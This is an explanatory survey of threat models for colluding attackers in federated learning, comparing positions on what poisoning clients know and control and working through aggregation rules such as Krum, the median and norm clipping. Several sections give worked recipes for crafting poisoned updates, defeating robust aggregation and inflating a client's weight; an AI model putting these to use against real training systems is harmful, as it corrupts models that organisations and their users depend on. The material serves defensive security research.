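# Threat models for colluding clients in federated learning: what attackers control, what they know, and how many are needed

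## How federated learning works and what a threat model specifies

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its holders, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change. A central server merges these changes into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and set out its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). By 2019, Google was using it in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in iOS 13, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

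Because the data stay private, the server cannot directly check whether a client trained honestly. A client that deliberately deviates from honest training is an attacker, and several attackers may work together. A threat model specifies what attackers want, what they can do and what they can see.

### One training round

The server picks some clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains the model on its own data using gradient descent, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's errors, and uploads the result. The server combines the uploads into a new global model and starts the next round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* estimates that a model trained on phones typically needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

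The usual way to combine the uploads is federated averaging, a weighted mean in which clients with more data count for more. If client $k$ holds $d_k$ training examples and returns the local model $w_k$, and $S$ is the set of clients in the round, the new global model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{d_k}{\sum_{j \in S} d_j}\, w_k$$

In *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), the weights cover only the clients in that round, so they add up to one.

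Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently at 1.0, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. After training, their copies stand at 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. The server weights each copy by the client's share of the examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), so the new global value is 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.66 = 1.05. The server can get the same value by averaging the local updates (the changes +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1) with the same weights and adding the result, +0.05, to the old value.

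Now suppose the smallest client is an attacker who wants the global value to be 5.0. The other two clients will together move it by +0.03, so the attacker can reach 5.0 exactly by sending an update of +39.7. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version: if the server uses any fixed weighted sum, one client that knows the other uploads can set the result to any value. An attacker who ignores the other uploads can still get nearly the same result, since sending +40 gives 5.03. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, add that late in training the honest updates are small and change little from round to round, so an attacker can estimate their sum from the previous global model. They also note that the damage from one such upload lasts only a few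 rounds.

### Millions of phones or a few dozen institutions

The kind of system determines how often an attacker can upload an update. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives a typical population of one million to ten billion devices, of which the server samples 50 to 5,000 per round. Most devices take part once or never. In cross-silo learning, the clients are usually 2 to 100 organisations, and nearly all take part in every round.

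This difference affects how often colluding clients can act in the same round. Suppose someone controls 1,000 phones out of 10 million and the server samples 1,000 phones per round. A round then contains 0.1 of the attacker's phones on average. About one round in ten contains at least one, and only about one in two hundred contains two or more that could coordinate on the same update. If twenty hospitals train together and all take part in every round, two dishonest ones can coordinate every time.

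### Rules that replace the average

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with methods that limit how far a few extreme updates can move the result. To see how the main ones work, suppose five clients of equal weight send updates to one parameter. Four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the fifth, an attacker, sends 40. The plain average is 8.86.

The coordinate-wise median, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) define in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. In the toy round, the median is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the attacker sent 40 million.

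The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. The server sorts the values, drops a fraction β from each end, and averages the rest. With β = 0.2, it drops 0.9 and 40 and returns about 1.13. Someone has to choose β in advance, which amounts to guessing how many attackers there are.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and keeps exactly one of them. For $n$ clients, of which the rule should tolerate $f$ bad ones, client $i$ gets the score

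$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $V_i$ is the client's update and $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it. The lowest score wins. With $f = 1$ in the toy round, each client counts its two nearest neighbours: the update 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the attacker scores about 3,000, and Krum returns 1.0. The restriction to near neighbours is there because of collusion. If the score counted distances to every update, one attacker could send something enormous to shift the centre of the whole group, and a second could place its own update at the shifted centre and win.

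Krum loses accuracy because it keeps only one update and discards the rest. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, while plain averaging reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum, which picks several updates by the same score and averages them, reached 86.2%. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes Multi-Krum as the version that practitioners often prefer and gives the first proof that it is robust. *Back to the Drawing Board* reported that, as of 2021, all deployed products still used plain averaging.

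All of these rules depend on honest clients resembling one another, but often they don't, because one person's photographs or typing are not a random sample of everyone's. Such data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues define it as the case where a model's error on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad guide to its overall error. Non-IID data makes honest updates vary more, which makes unusual honest clients look like attackers and real attackers harder to detect.

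### Goal, capability, knowledge

Shejwalkar and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's objective, capability and knowledge. Most papers in the field fit this division, even when they use different terms.

The attacker usually has one of two goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs. In an example from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, an image classifier labels green cars as birds and otherwise works normally. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a modest untargeted attack is hard to notice. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy instead of 85% has no unattacked version to compare it with.

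An attacker's capability includes what it can corrupt, how many clients it controls, how often they take part, and whether it can adapt as training goes on. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data or labels, and the client's software then trains on them as usual. In *PCDM* (2026), for example, the attacker uses a generative model to build the poisoned dataset and cannot interfere with training itself. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update directly before the client sends it. Model poisoning is stronger in principle, since no dataset may exist that would produce the update the attacker wants. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Bad data can never make an honest training program report a gradient of 50 for this function, but an attacker who writes the update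 by hand can report one. However, model poisoning requires the attacker to break into the device rather than just feed it bad examples.

An attacker's knowledge has several components, which papers do not always separate. One is the global model, which every participating client receives, although a data poisoner who never breaks into the device may not see it. Another is the aggregation rule. A third, over which the positions below differ, is the honest clients' data and updates. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes full knowledge, in which the attacker knows every client's local data and local model, from partial knowledge, in which the attacker knows only those of the clients it controls. The meanings of such terms vary between papers. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*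 (2025), a "partial-knowledge" attacker knows how many honest clients there are but not what they upload, and a "local-knowledge" attacker does not know even that number.

### What "collusion" means

The word collusion covers at least three arrangements, and some of the disagreement in this field comes from mixing them up.

Attackers may exchange information during a round. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes the usual form, in which one attacker works out what an honest update would look like, alters it in a harmful direction, and sends the result to the others, who all submit the same update or a similar one. *EnCAgg* (2026) allows a looser version, in which attackers may share poisoned updates but each decides independently in each round whether to attack or act honestly.

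Attackers may also follow a plan that somebody fixed beforehand. Malware that infects many phones can carry the same instructions to each of them, and the phones then push the model the same way without exchanging a word. Mouri and colleagues call this non-collusive. Their definition compares what two compromised clients have learned since the round began. If $K_i$ is everything client $i$ knows when it writes its update and $P_i$ is what it knew before the round, the attack is non-collusive when

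$$(K_i \setminus P_i) \cap (K_j \setminus P_j) = \varnothing$$

for every pair of clients. (Taken literally this needs a small repair. Both clients have just received the same global model from the server, so that has to count as prior knowledge too.)

Other researchers call the same arrangement collusion. *Securing Federated Learning against Overwhelming Collusive Attackers* (Ranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studies clients that all swap the same two labels in their data before training, for example marking images of 0 as 1 and the reverse, and treats them as colluding because they share an objective. The attack requires no contact between clients once training has begun, so it would be non-collusive under the definition in *XFED*. Results about "colluding attackers" in one of these papers therefore can't be compared directly with results about "non-colluding attackers" in the other.

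Finally, one person may run several clients. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) uses the term Sybil attack both when one attacker creates fictitious clients and when separate attackers join forces. A single operator doesn't have to manage trust or secrecy among partners, but the compromised devices still need a way to reach the operator. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), the malicious clients never contact each other but report to an orchestrating server, which logs their updates before they are sent and adjusts them from round to round. This counts as collusion under Mouri and colleagues' definition, which treats clients as non-colluding only if they contact neither each other nor an outside command server.

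*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists "within-update collusion", where participants in the current round coordinate on its update; "cross-update collusion", where past participants coordinate with future ones; and attackers who cannot coordinate at all. Coordination across rounds suits cross-device systems, where two attackers seldom take part in the same round. The list has no separate entry for a plan that attackers agree on before training starts.

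In privacy research, collusion means that some clients, with or without the server, pool what they see to reconstruct another client's data or model. In *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022), up to n − 1 parties may combine their views against the remaining one while following the training procedure correctly. They try to learn private information and do not damage the model. Work on poisoning generally assumes an honest server and does not consider this threat.

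### Four positions on which attacker to assume

In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) describe what they call the standard setting for testing robust rules, in which attackers can send whatever they like, may coordinate, and may know the current global model. The setting doesn't specify whether attackers see honest updates, how they coordinate, or how many of them it is reasonable to expect, and four papers each answer these questions differently.

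| | Colluders who know everything | Colluders who see only their own models | Attackers who do not communicate | Attackers a deployed system is likely to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Blanchard and colleagues | Ranjan and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| Control | Send any update at all | Full control of compromised devices | Change the update before upload | Either corrupt the data or change the update |
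| Honest clients' updates | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Aggregation rule | Known | Outside their control; knowledge of it not specified | Unknown | Known |
| Contact between attackers | Unrestricted | Shared objective; contact not specified | None, directly or through a server | May pool data and updates |
| Number | Up to f of n clients | At least 2 | Not part of the definition | At most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, 0.01% for model poisoning |

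Each threat model gives attackers more power in some respects and less in others, so the models do not rank neatly from strong to weak. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow very few attackers, but let them pool what they have and assume they know which rule the server uses. Mouri and colleagues allow neither pooling nor knowledge of the rule, but set no such limit on the number of attackers. Ranjan and colleagues give attackers full control of the device, but study an attack that only changes labels.

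## First position: assume colluders who know everything

In the threat model of Blanchard and colleagues, up to f of the n clients are attackers who know the server's aggregation rule, see every update the other clients send, and can plan together before sending their own. Because the server applies a fixed function to the updates, the attackers can calculate the next global model in advance and test as many malicious updates as they like before choosing. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) made the same assumption in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* and also let the set of attackers change from round to round.

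The field calls such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way. They know everything, but their actions are limited. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020), a single adversary controls all the Byzantine machines and can delay messages, but it can't alter what honest machines send.

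Recent papers still make this assumption. *ProDiGy* (2025), a robust aggregation rule, adopts full knowledge plus collusion as the "strongest adversarial model", and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) does the same. However, the word "Byzantine" no longer implies full knowledge. Shome and Eiers use it for their standard setting, which does not specify whether attackers see honest updates.

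### The case for assuming so much

The assumption that colluders know everything began as a way to avoid predicting what will go wrong. The conference paper *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of failure alongside deliberate attacks. A guarantee that holds no matter what the bad clients send covers all of these.

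It also covers every attacker who knows less, as Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, point out. An attack is a recipe that turns what the attackers see into what they send, and attackers who see more can always ignore the extra. If $H(D, A)$ is the harm that attack $A$ does to a system with defence $D$, then for the same number of attackers

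$$\max_{A \in \text{partial}} H(D, A) \;\le\; \max_{A \in \text{full}} H(D, A)$$

where the two sets contain the attacks available with partial and with full knowledge.

Holders of this view also doubt that a server can rely on keeping its aggregation rule secret. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) call full knowledge "worst-case but realistic", partly because the server may publish its rule. In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) say that a hidden rule may not stay hidden if the server uses the same one every round, since attackers can try one attack after another and keep whichever does the most damage.

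Zhao and colleagues propose a server that draws a rule at random each round from a hidden list. Suppose the list has two rules, and each has a tailored attack that does 10 units of harm against that rule and 2 against the other. Attackers who know which rule is coming do 10 units of harm every round. If the server picks each rule with equal probability, either attack averages 6, even when the attackers know both rules and the odds. Zhao and colleagues credit this kind of reduction to secrecy and randomness together, but in this example randomness alone produces it. Hiding the list helps further only when some attacks do better on average than others, since attackers may then pick a poor one. Secrecy about the design is therefore a weak defence. An unpredictable draw is useful, but a model in which attackers can foresee the server's output excludes this defence.

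Fang and colleagues assume that one thing is hidden from attackers, the synthetic updates that their server adds to the real ones before taking a median or trimmed mean. But the server makes these by copying the client update that lies furthest from the extreme values, so attackers who knew every update and the whole procedure could work them out.

The evidence that honest updates leak is mixed. Fang and colleagues suggest that attackers might eavesdrop on the connection between clients and server, which encryption should normally prevent. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe an estimate from the previous global model that needs no eavesdropping. However, it gives only the sum of the honest updates, whereas the median and Krum depend on how individual updates are spread. Attackers get individual updates most easily in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange updates directly,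 without a central server. In *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for that setting, every client sees its neighbours' updates, though attackers don't know the layout of the rest of the network.

### What Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee promises

The guarantee concerns gradients. A gradient points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and the server moves the model the opposite way. Let $g$ be the true gradient. Honest clients send independent estimates of it, which equal $g$ on average, and attackers replace up to $f$ of the $n$ estimates with vectors $B_1, \dots, B_f$ of their own. Call the server's output $F$. The rule is "(α, f)-Byzantine resilient", for some angle α below 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions wherever the bad vectors appear in the list. The main one is

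$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \;\ge\; (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\lVert g \rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the angle between two vectors is less than 90 degrees. The condition therefore requires the server's output to point, on average, roughly the same way as the true gradient $g$. If α is 30 degrees, the average output must have a component along $g$ at least half as long as $g$ itself.

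The other condition limits the size of the output, so that attackers can't cause rare, enormous steps that average out to something harmless. For $r$ = 2, 3 and 4, the average of $\lVert F \rVert^r$ must stay below a linear combination of products $\mathbb{E}\lVert G \rVert^{r_1} \cdots \mathbb{E}\lVert G \rVert^{r_{n-1}}$, where $G$ is an honest estimate and the exponents add up to $r$.

The definition covers attackers with full knowledge because it allows the bad vectors to be "possibly dependent" on the honest ones. If the bad vectors had to be statistically independent of the honest ones, the guarantee would cover only attackers who write their updates without seeing the honest ones. It would exclude, for example, an attacker who reads the honest updates, averages them and sends the average times −0.1, because that vector depends completely on the honest updates. The definition also allows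 the bad vectors to depend on each other, so it covers collusion.

This dependence also makes the proof for Krum difficult. When Krum picks an honest update, the usual statistics apply, but when it picks an attacker's update, nothing is known about how the attacker chose it. Blanchard and colleagues note that Krum picks a bad update only if its score is no higher than any honest client's. Such an update must lie near honest updates, which lets them bound its distance from the true gradient using only distances between honest updates.

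The result holds if $2f + 2 < n$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest estimate and the true gradient. For 25 clients and one attacker, η is about 7, so the true gradient must be about seven times as long as the typical honest error. With 11 attackers, it must be 59 times as long. Clients can reduce their errors by averaging over more examples, but a hundredfold increase in examples reduces the error only tenfold.

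The guarantee assumes that attackers know everything, but it also requires honest clients to draw from the same distribution, which non-IID data violates. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* cautions that real learning problems often don't meet the assumptions behind such guarantees. A proof against all-knowing attackers also covers weaker ones, but only where honest clients share a distribution.

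### How all-knowing attackers beat the median and Krum

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) also assumes colluders who know everything and can "spy" on honest clients. Its attacks on two robust aggregation rules use the idea that an aggregate can be close to the honest clients' average and still point in the wrong direction.

In their toy case for the median, three honest clients send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one parameter, and two attackers send −4 and −2. In order, the values are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1. The honest mean is 0.1, so the server should lower the parameter slightly, but it raises the parameter instead. Plain averaging would have given −1.14, so the median makes the error much smaller but still has the wrong sign.

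These attackers need to know only the sign of the honest mean. Any two values below −0.1 produce the same median, so they can send any large value with the opposite sign. Xie and colleagues prove that this works on average when attackers are one short of a majority and the true gradient is small compared with the spread of the honest gradients. The true gradient eventually becomes that small in any successful training run, because it shrinks towards zero while the noise remains.

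Colluders need a subtler attack against Krum. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the client with the lowest score. Each attacker's nearest neighbours are the other two attackers, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1. Here it does help to know where the honest values lie, because three copies of −4 would be too far from any honest value to be selected.

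This doesn't contradict the 2017 theorem, because the theorem's condition isn't met here. For nine clients and three attackers, η is about 11, and the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the theorem requires a gradient of about 2, ten times the honest mean. Xie and colleagues point out that, in general, Krum's condition must fail as training converges, so the guarantee no longer holds near the end of training.

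They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. The attackers sent the honest average multiplied by −ε. With 12 attackers, the median failed for positive ε, and training got stuck even when the attackers sent zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed for small values of ε and at ε = 1, but withstood large ones. Blanchard and colleagues had earlier tested Krum against attackers who knew everything, in an attack they called "omniscient", and Krum had withstood it. According to Xie and colleagues, Krum passed that test because the attackers sent the reversed gradient scaled up by a large factor, which is the version Krum rejects most easily.

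Later theory offers weaker guarantees that can still be useful. Fedin and Gorbunov call an aggregate $\hat{x}$ robust if its average squared distance from the honest mean is at most $c\delta\sigma^2$, where δ is the share of attackers, σ² measures how much honest updates differ, and $c$ is a constant. The median in the toy case has the wrong sign but still satisfies this inequality with $c$ = 1.25. Accordingly, for their own training method, they prove under one set of assumptions that the model reaches a neighbourhood of the best solution, and that this neighbourhood grows with the share of attackers and the noise.

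### The objection that no client sees this much

In ordinary federated learning, a client sends its update to the server and never sees anyone else's. Critics therefore say that the worst-case assumption describes an attacker who doesn't exist. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) tests its defence against attackers who receive every honest update, although it says that its own protocol would keep that information from attackers.

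PoCQ is a decentralised system designed for hospitals. In each round, every participant first publishes a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that commits it to the content without revealing it. Once all the hashes are in, each participant sends its update to between four and six assigned validators. They compare the lengths of the update's parts and its overall direction with those of the other updates they hold, then vote on whether to accept it. An attacker must therefore commit to an update before seeing any honest one from that round. Abed and colleagues still give attackers a complete view, which they call "a deliberate concession", so that PoCQ faces the strongest published attacks.

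Assuming full knowledge probably concedes less to colluders than it seems to. No single participant sees more than a few updates, but colluders can pool theirs. If validators are assigned roughly at random, four colluders among 20 participants would together receive about three quarters of the honest updates in each round. These updates would arrive too late to use in that round, but the colluders could use them in the next, and honest updates change little between rounds late in training.

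Abed and colleagues ran 50 rounds on PathMNIST, a set of colon-tissue images in nine classes, with four attackers among 20 participants. Two of their attacks are blind, meaning that an attacker alters its own update without looking at others: one adds random noise, and the other reverses the update's sign. The other three use all the honest updates. LIE shifts the honest average by an amount small enough to look ordinary. (It comes from *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which introduced a version for attackers who see only the data of clients they control.) Min-Max moves as far as possible while staying no further from any honest update than honest updates are from each other. The Fang attack, named after the first author of *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailors the update to an assumed aggregation rule. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on non-IID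 data:

| Attack | Sees honest updates | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Krum | PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 77.57 | 76.89 | 45.53 | 77.59 |
| Random noise | No | 74.65 | 75.38 | 44.20 | 76.81 |
| Sign reversal | No | 67.94 | 67.65 | 42.51 | 77.21 |
| LIE | Yes | 77.02 | 76.22 | 55.28 | 76.74 |
| Min-Max | Yes | 75.55 | 74.64 | 46.43 | 76.25 |
| Fang | Yes | 76.76 | 72.90 | 41.88 | 76.37 |

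### Whether such tests give an upper bound on harm

Defenders of the worst-case assumption reply that unrealistic knowledge doesn't weaken a safety test. They argue that a system that survives attackers who see everything should also survive attackers who see less, so the test gives an upper bound on harm. The inequality above supports this only for the most harmful attack that full knowledge allows. An experiment runs only a few particular attacks, and the harm each one does is a lower bound on the worst case.

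The PoCQ results show that the gap can be wide. Against plain averaging, the most damaging attack with full knowledge lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, while reversing the sign, which requires no knowledge of other clients, lowered it by 9.6. An all-knowing attacker could also have reversed the sign, so the strongest attack with full knowledge is still at least as damaging as the strongest without it. But treating the three informed attacks as an upper bound would have underestimated the harm almost fivefold. They probably did less harm because they give up damage in order to look honest, and plain averaging has no filter to evade. Under Krum, LIE raised accuracy by nearly ten points. Krum keeps a single update, and a forged update near the honest average may well be better than any one client's real update.

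The ranking of attacks therefore depends on the defense they face. PoCQ rejected more than 90% of the updates in both blind attacks but none of the LIE updates, which pointed closer to the consensus direction than honest updates did. Of the five attacks, LIE is the best at avoiding detection but among the least damaging. The ranking also depends on the data. When all participants had similar data, Min-Max damaged plain averaging slightly more than sign reversal did.

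With 20% attackers, the ranking of defences also depends on whether the attacks are informed or blind. Plain averaging has a mean accuracy of 76.4% across the three informed attacks, level with PoCQ and about two points above the trimmed mean. Those tests alone could suggest that no defence is needed. Across the two blind attacks, plain averaging falls to 71.3%, just below the trimmed mean, while PoCQ reaches 77.0%. Abed and colleagues expect informed attacks to matter more at higher shares of attackers, but they used only the blind attacks when they raised the number of attackers from 4 to 11. Their only indication of how informed attacks perform at a higher share is a run in which removals and suspensions left four Fang attackers among ten active participants, and PoCQ's accuracy fell to 67.7%.

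Even exact upper bounds would not settle which defence to use. Suppose defence A loses at most 10 points to an all-knowing attacker and 8 to a blind one, while defence B loses at most 15 and 1. A is better in the worst case, but B is much better if attackers are blind, so ranking defences by their worst-case bounds doesn't predict how they would rank in a real system. A test that gives attackers every honest update also can't measure how much a protocol gains by hiding them. Measuring the benefit of PoCQ's commitment step would require running the same attacks twice, once with the full view and once with only the updates that colluding validators could have collected by the previous round.

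## Second position: assume colluders who control their own training and see only their own models

Ranjan and colleagues take this position, giving the adversary "full control of the compromised devices" but no access to the data or models of honest ones. They make four assumptions: the clients' data are non-IID, no client has access to another's local model, clients have no control over the aggregation algorithm, and there are at least two attackers.

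### What the four assumptions allow and rule out

The first assumption drops a condition that Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee needed. Non-IID data make attackers harder to detect, but also make the attackers' own data a poorer guide to what honest clients will send. Both effects grow as clients' data differ more. The differences were fairly modest in Ranjan and colleagues' experiments, which divided images in ten classes among 50 clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares, with parameter 0.9. Smaller values make the shares more uneven, but at 0.9 most clients still hold some images of most classes.

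Taken literally, the second assumption would stop attackers from sharing their models with each other, which would rule out much of what people mean by collusion. Ranjan and colleagues protect only the honest devices in their description of the adversary, so the sensible reading is that attackers may pool their own models but can't see anyone else's. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) explicitly states that honest clients cannot observe other clients' weights, while malicious clients can share information.

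Even without seeing honest updates, attackers can sometimes work them out. The threat model in *PRoVeFL* (2026) includes clients who try this by comparing successive global models. Suppose a server averages ten updates with equal weight, and two colluders each sent +0.5 for some parameter. If the global value rises by 0.18, the ten updates add up to 1.8. The other eight must add up to 0.8, so the honest average was 0.1. In general, if the global model changes by $\Delta$ and the $m$ attackers among $n$ clients sent $a_1, \dots, a_m$, then

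$$\bar{u}_{\text{honest}} = \frac{n\Delta - \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j}{n - m}$$

The colluders get this figure one round late, and only if they know $n$ and receive the global model both before and after the update. If only one client is honest, the formula gives that client's exact update, and the second assumption fails. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025), an encrypted form of federated learning, requires at least two honest clients to be secure against collusion.

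Krum reveals more because it keeps a single update. If the server applies that update unchanged, anyone can recover it by comparing the old and new global models, but they can't tell which client sent it. Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* that choosing one client's update raises privacy concerns.

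Under the third assumption, the attackers cannot compromise the server, though they may or may not know which rule it uses. Yıldırım and colleagues also assume that clients may collude and the server may not, because large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers, while clients are individuals who may be anonymous. That reasoning fits a phone keyboard better than a group of banks, where the clients are regulated too. Yıldırım and colleagues also analyse a version in which the server colludes too. *PRoVeFL* uses two or more servers and requires only one of them to be honest, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* allows for a corrupted server.

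### Why these assumptions fit the protocol

The main argument for this position is that it gives attackers exactly what the protocol gives any client. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's production system, in which a selected phone receives a plan from the server, takes the data the plan specifies from an app's store of examples, computes an update and reports it. The phone never receives another phone's update. Someone who takes over the phone gets the plan, the global model and the phone's own data, and needs a further breach to get anything else. The strongest attacker in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* makes such a breach by intercepting honest clients' uploads to the server.

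Researchers who also test all-knowing attackers often accept this point. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* describes full knowledge as having "limited applicability in practice" and uses it only to estimate an upper bound on the threat. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), an attack on models that adapt to each client's data during use, assumes an attacker who sees only the global model the server broadcasts.

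The protocol argument supports the limit on what attackers know, but not the separate claim that they fully control their own training. That claim rests on training happening on the client's machine, where the server can't observe it.

### What full control of training includes

The attacker can add, alter or delete training examples and change their labels. Ranjan and colleagues' attackers swap the labels "T-shirt" and "Trouser" in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. In *FedPoisonTTP*, the attacker inserts poisoned examples or slightly perturbs existing ones, and keeps the mix of labels balanced so it doesn't look odd.

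The attacker can also leave the data unchanged and alter the training program. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. If the attacker reverses the sign of the loss, the same program makes the model worse. One attack in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* does this, and its compromised clients can also run a different number of training passes from honest ones. More passes or larger steps usually produce a larger update, which shifts the average more.

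An attacker who controls the upload doesn't have to train at all, but training helps in choosing what to send. In a second attack from the same paper, the compromised clients train two models. One is a harmful target $w^*$, and the other is an ordinary model $\hat{w}$, which serves as a guess at what honest clients will send. If $m$ of the $n$ clients are compromised and the server takes a plain average, each of them sends

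$$\frac{n\,w^* - (n - m)\,\hat{w}}{m}$$

Suppose two of ten clients are attackers who want the average to be 5 and guess that each honest client will send 1. Each attacker then sends 21, and if the guess is right, the average of two 21s and eight 1s is 5. The attackers haven't seen any honest model, but they need to know how many clients there are.

Colluders have two further powers that don't involve the content of the update. One is to overstate how many training examples they have. In Ranjan and colleagues' system, as in federated averaging generally, a client's weight depends on its share of the training examples. If the server can't see the data, it has to rely on the number the client reports. In the toy round from the first section, clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples send updates of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, and the global value goes from 1.0 to 1.05. If the smallest client claims 9,100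 examples and sends the same update, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91 and the global value goes to about 1.19. This gives the attacker some control over aggregation despite the third assumption. A server can counter this by weighting clients equally or by capping the number of examples each may contribute.

A client can also drop out. If the client with 600 examples trains normally and then sends nothing, the remaining two bring the global value down to 0.975 instead of up to 1.05. The server can't easily treat this as an attack, because phones often lose their connection. However, a client can't make the server select it, and the attacker in *FedPoisonTTP* has to wait for the server's random draw.

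Attackers can also exploit encryption. Cai and colleagues consider clients who submit a faulty ciphertext or decryption key so that the server can't decrypt the round's result.

### Checks on the format and length of an update

A server can refuse uploads that don't have the right form. Some protocols leave almost no choice of form, because they use local differential privacy, in which each client randomises its upload so that nobody can infer much about its data. In one of the protocols that *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* attacks, each uploaded parameter must take one of two values,

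$$c \pm r\,\frac{e^{\epsilon} + 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}$$

where $c$ and $r$ set the centre and range and a smaller $\epsilon$ means more privacy. The server can easily spot and discard anything else.

With $c = 0$, $r = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the permitted values are about +2.16 and −2.16. An honest client whose true value is 0.2 sends +2.16 with probability 0.546 and −2.16 otherwise, so its uploads average 0.2. An attacker with the same true value can always send +2.16. Each upload is valid, but the attacker's average upload is almost eleven times the honest client's. The strict format prevents enormous values but doesn't stop the attacker from choosing which permitted value to send.

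A norm limit restricts the length of the whole update, whatever its format. If an update $v$ is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server multiplies it by $\tau / \lVert v \rVert$, which shortens it to $\tau$ without changing its direction. In the toy round, an attacker with a weight of 0.1 who sends +39.7 would normally raise the global value by 3.97. With $\tau = 0.2$, the most it can add is 0.02. When there are several colluders with weights $p_j$, their combined push is at most

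$$\tau \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j$$

This bound holds however the attackers made their updates, so it doesn't require checking their devices. But it depends on the weights, so the attacker who claimed 9,100 examples can still move the value by 0.91 × 0.2, or about 0.18, in each round. These changes can also add up over many rounds, an effect that *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* relies on.

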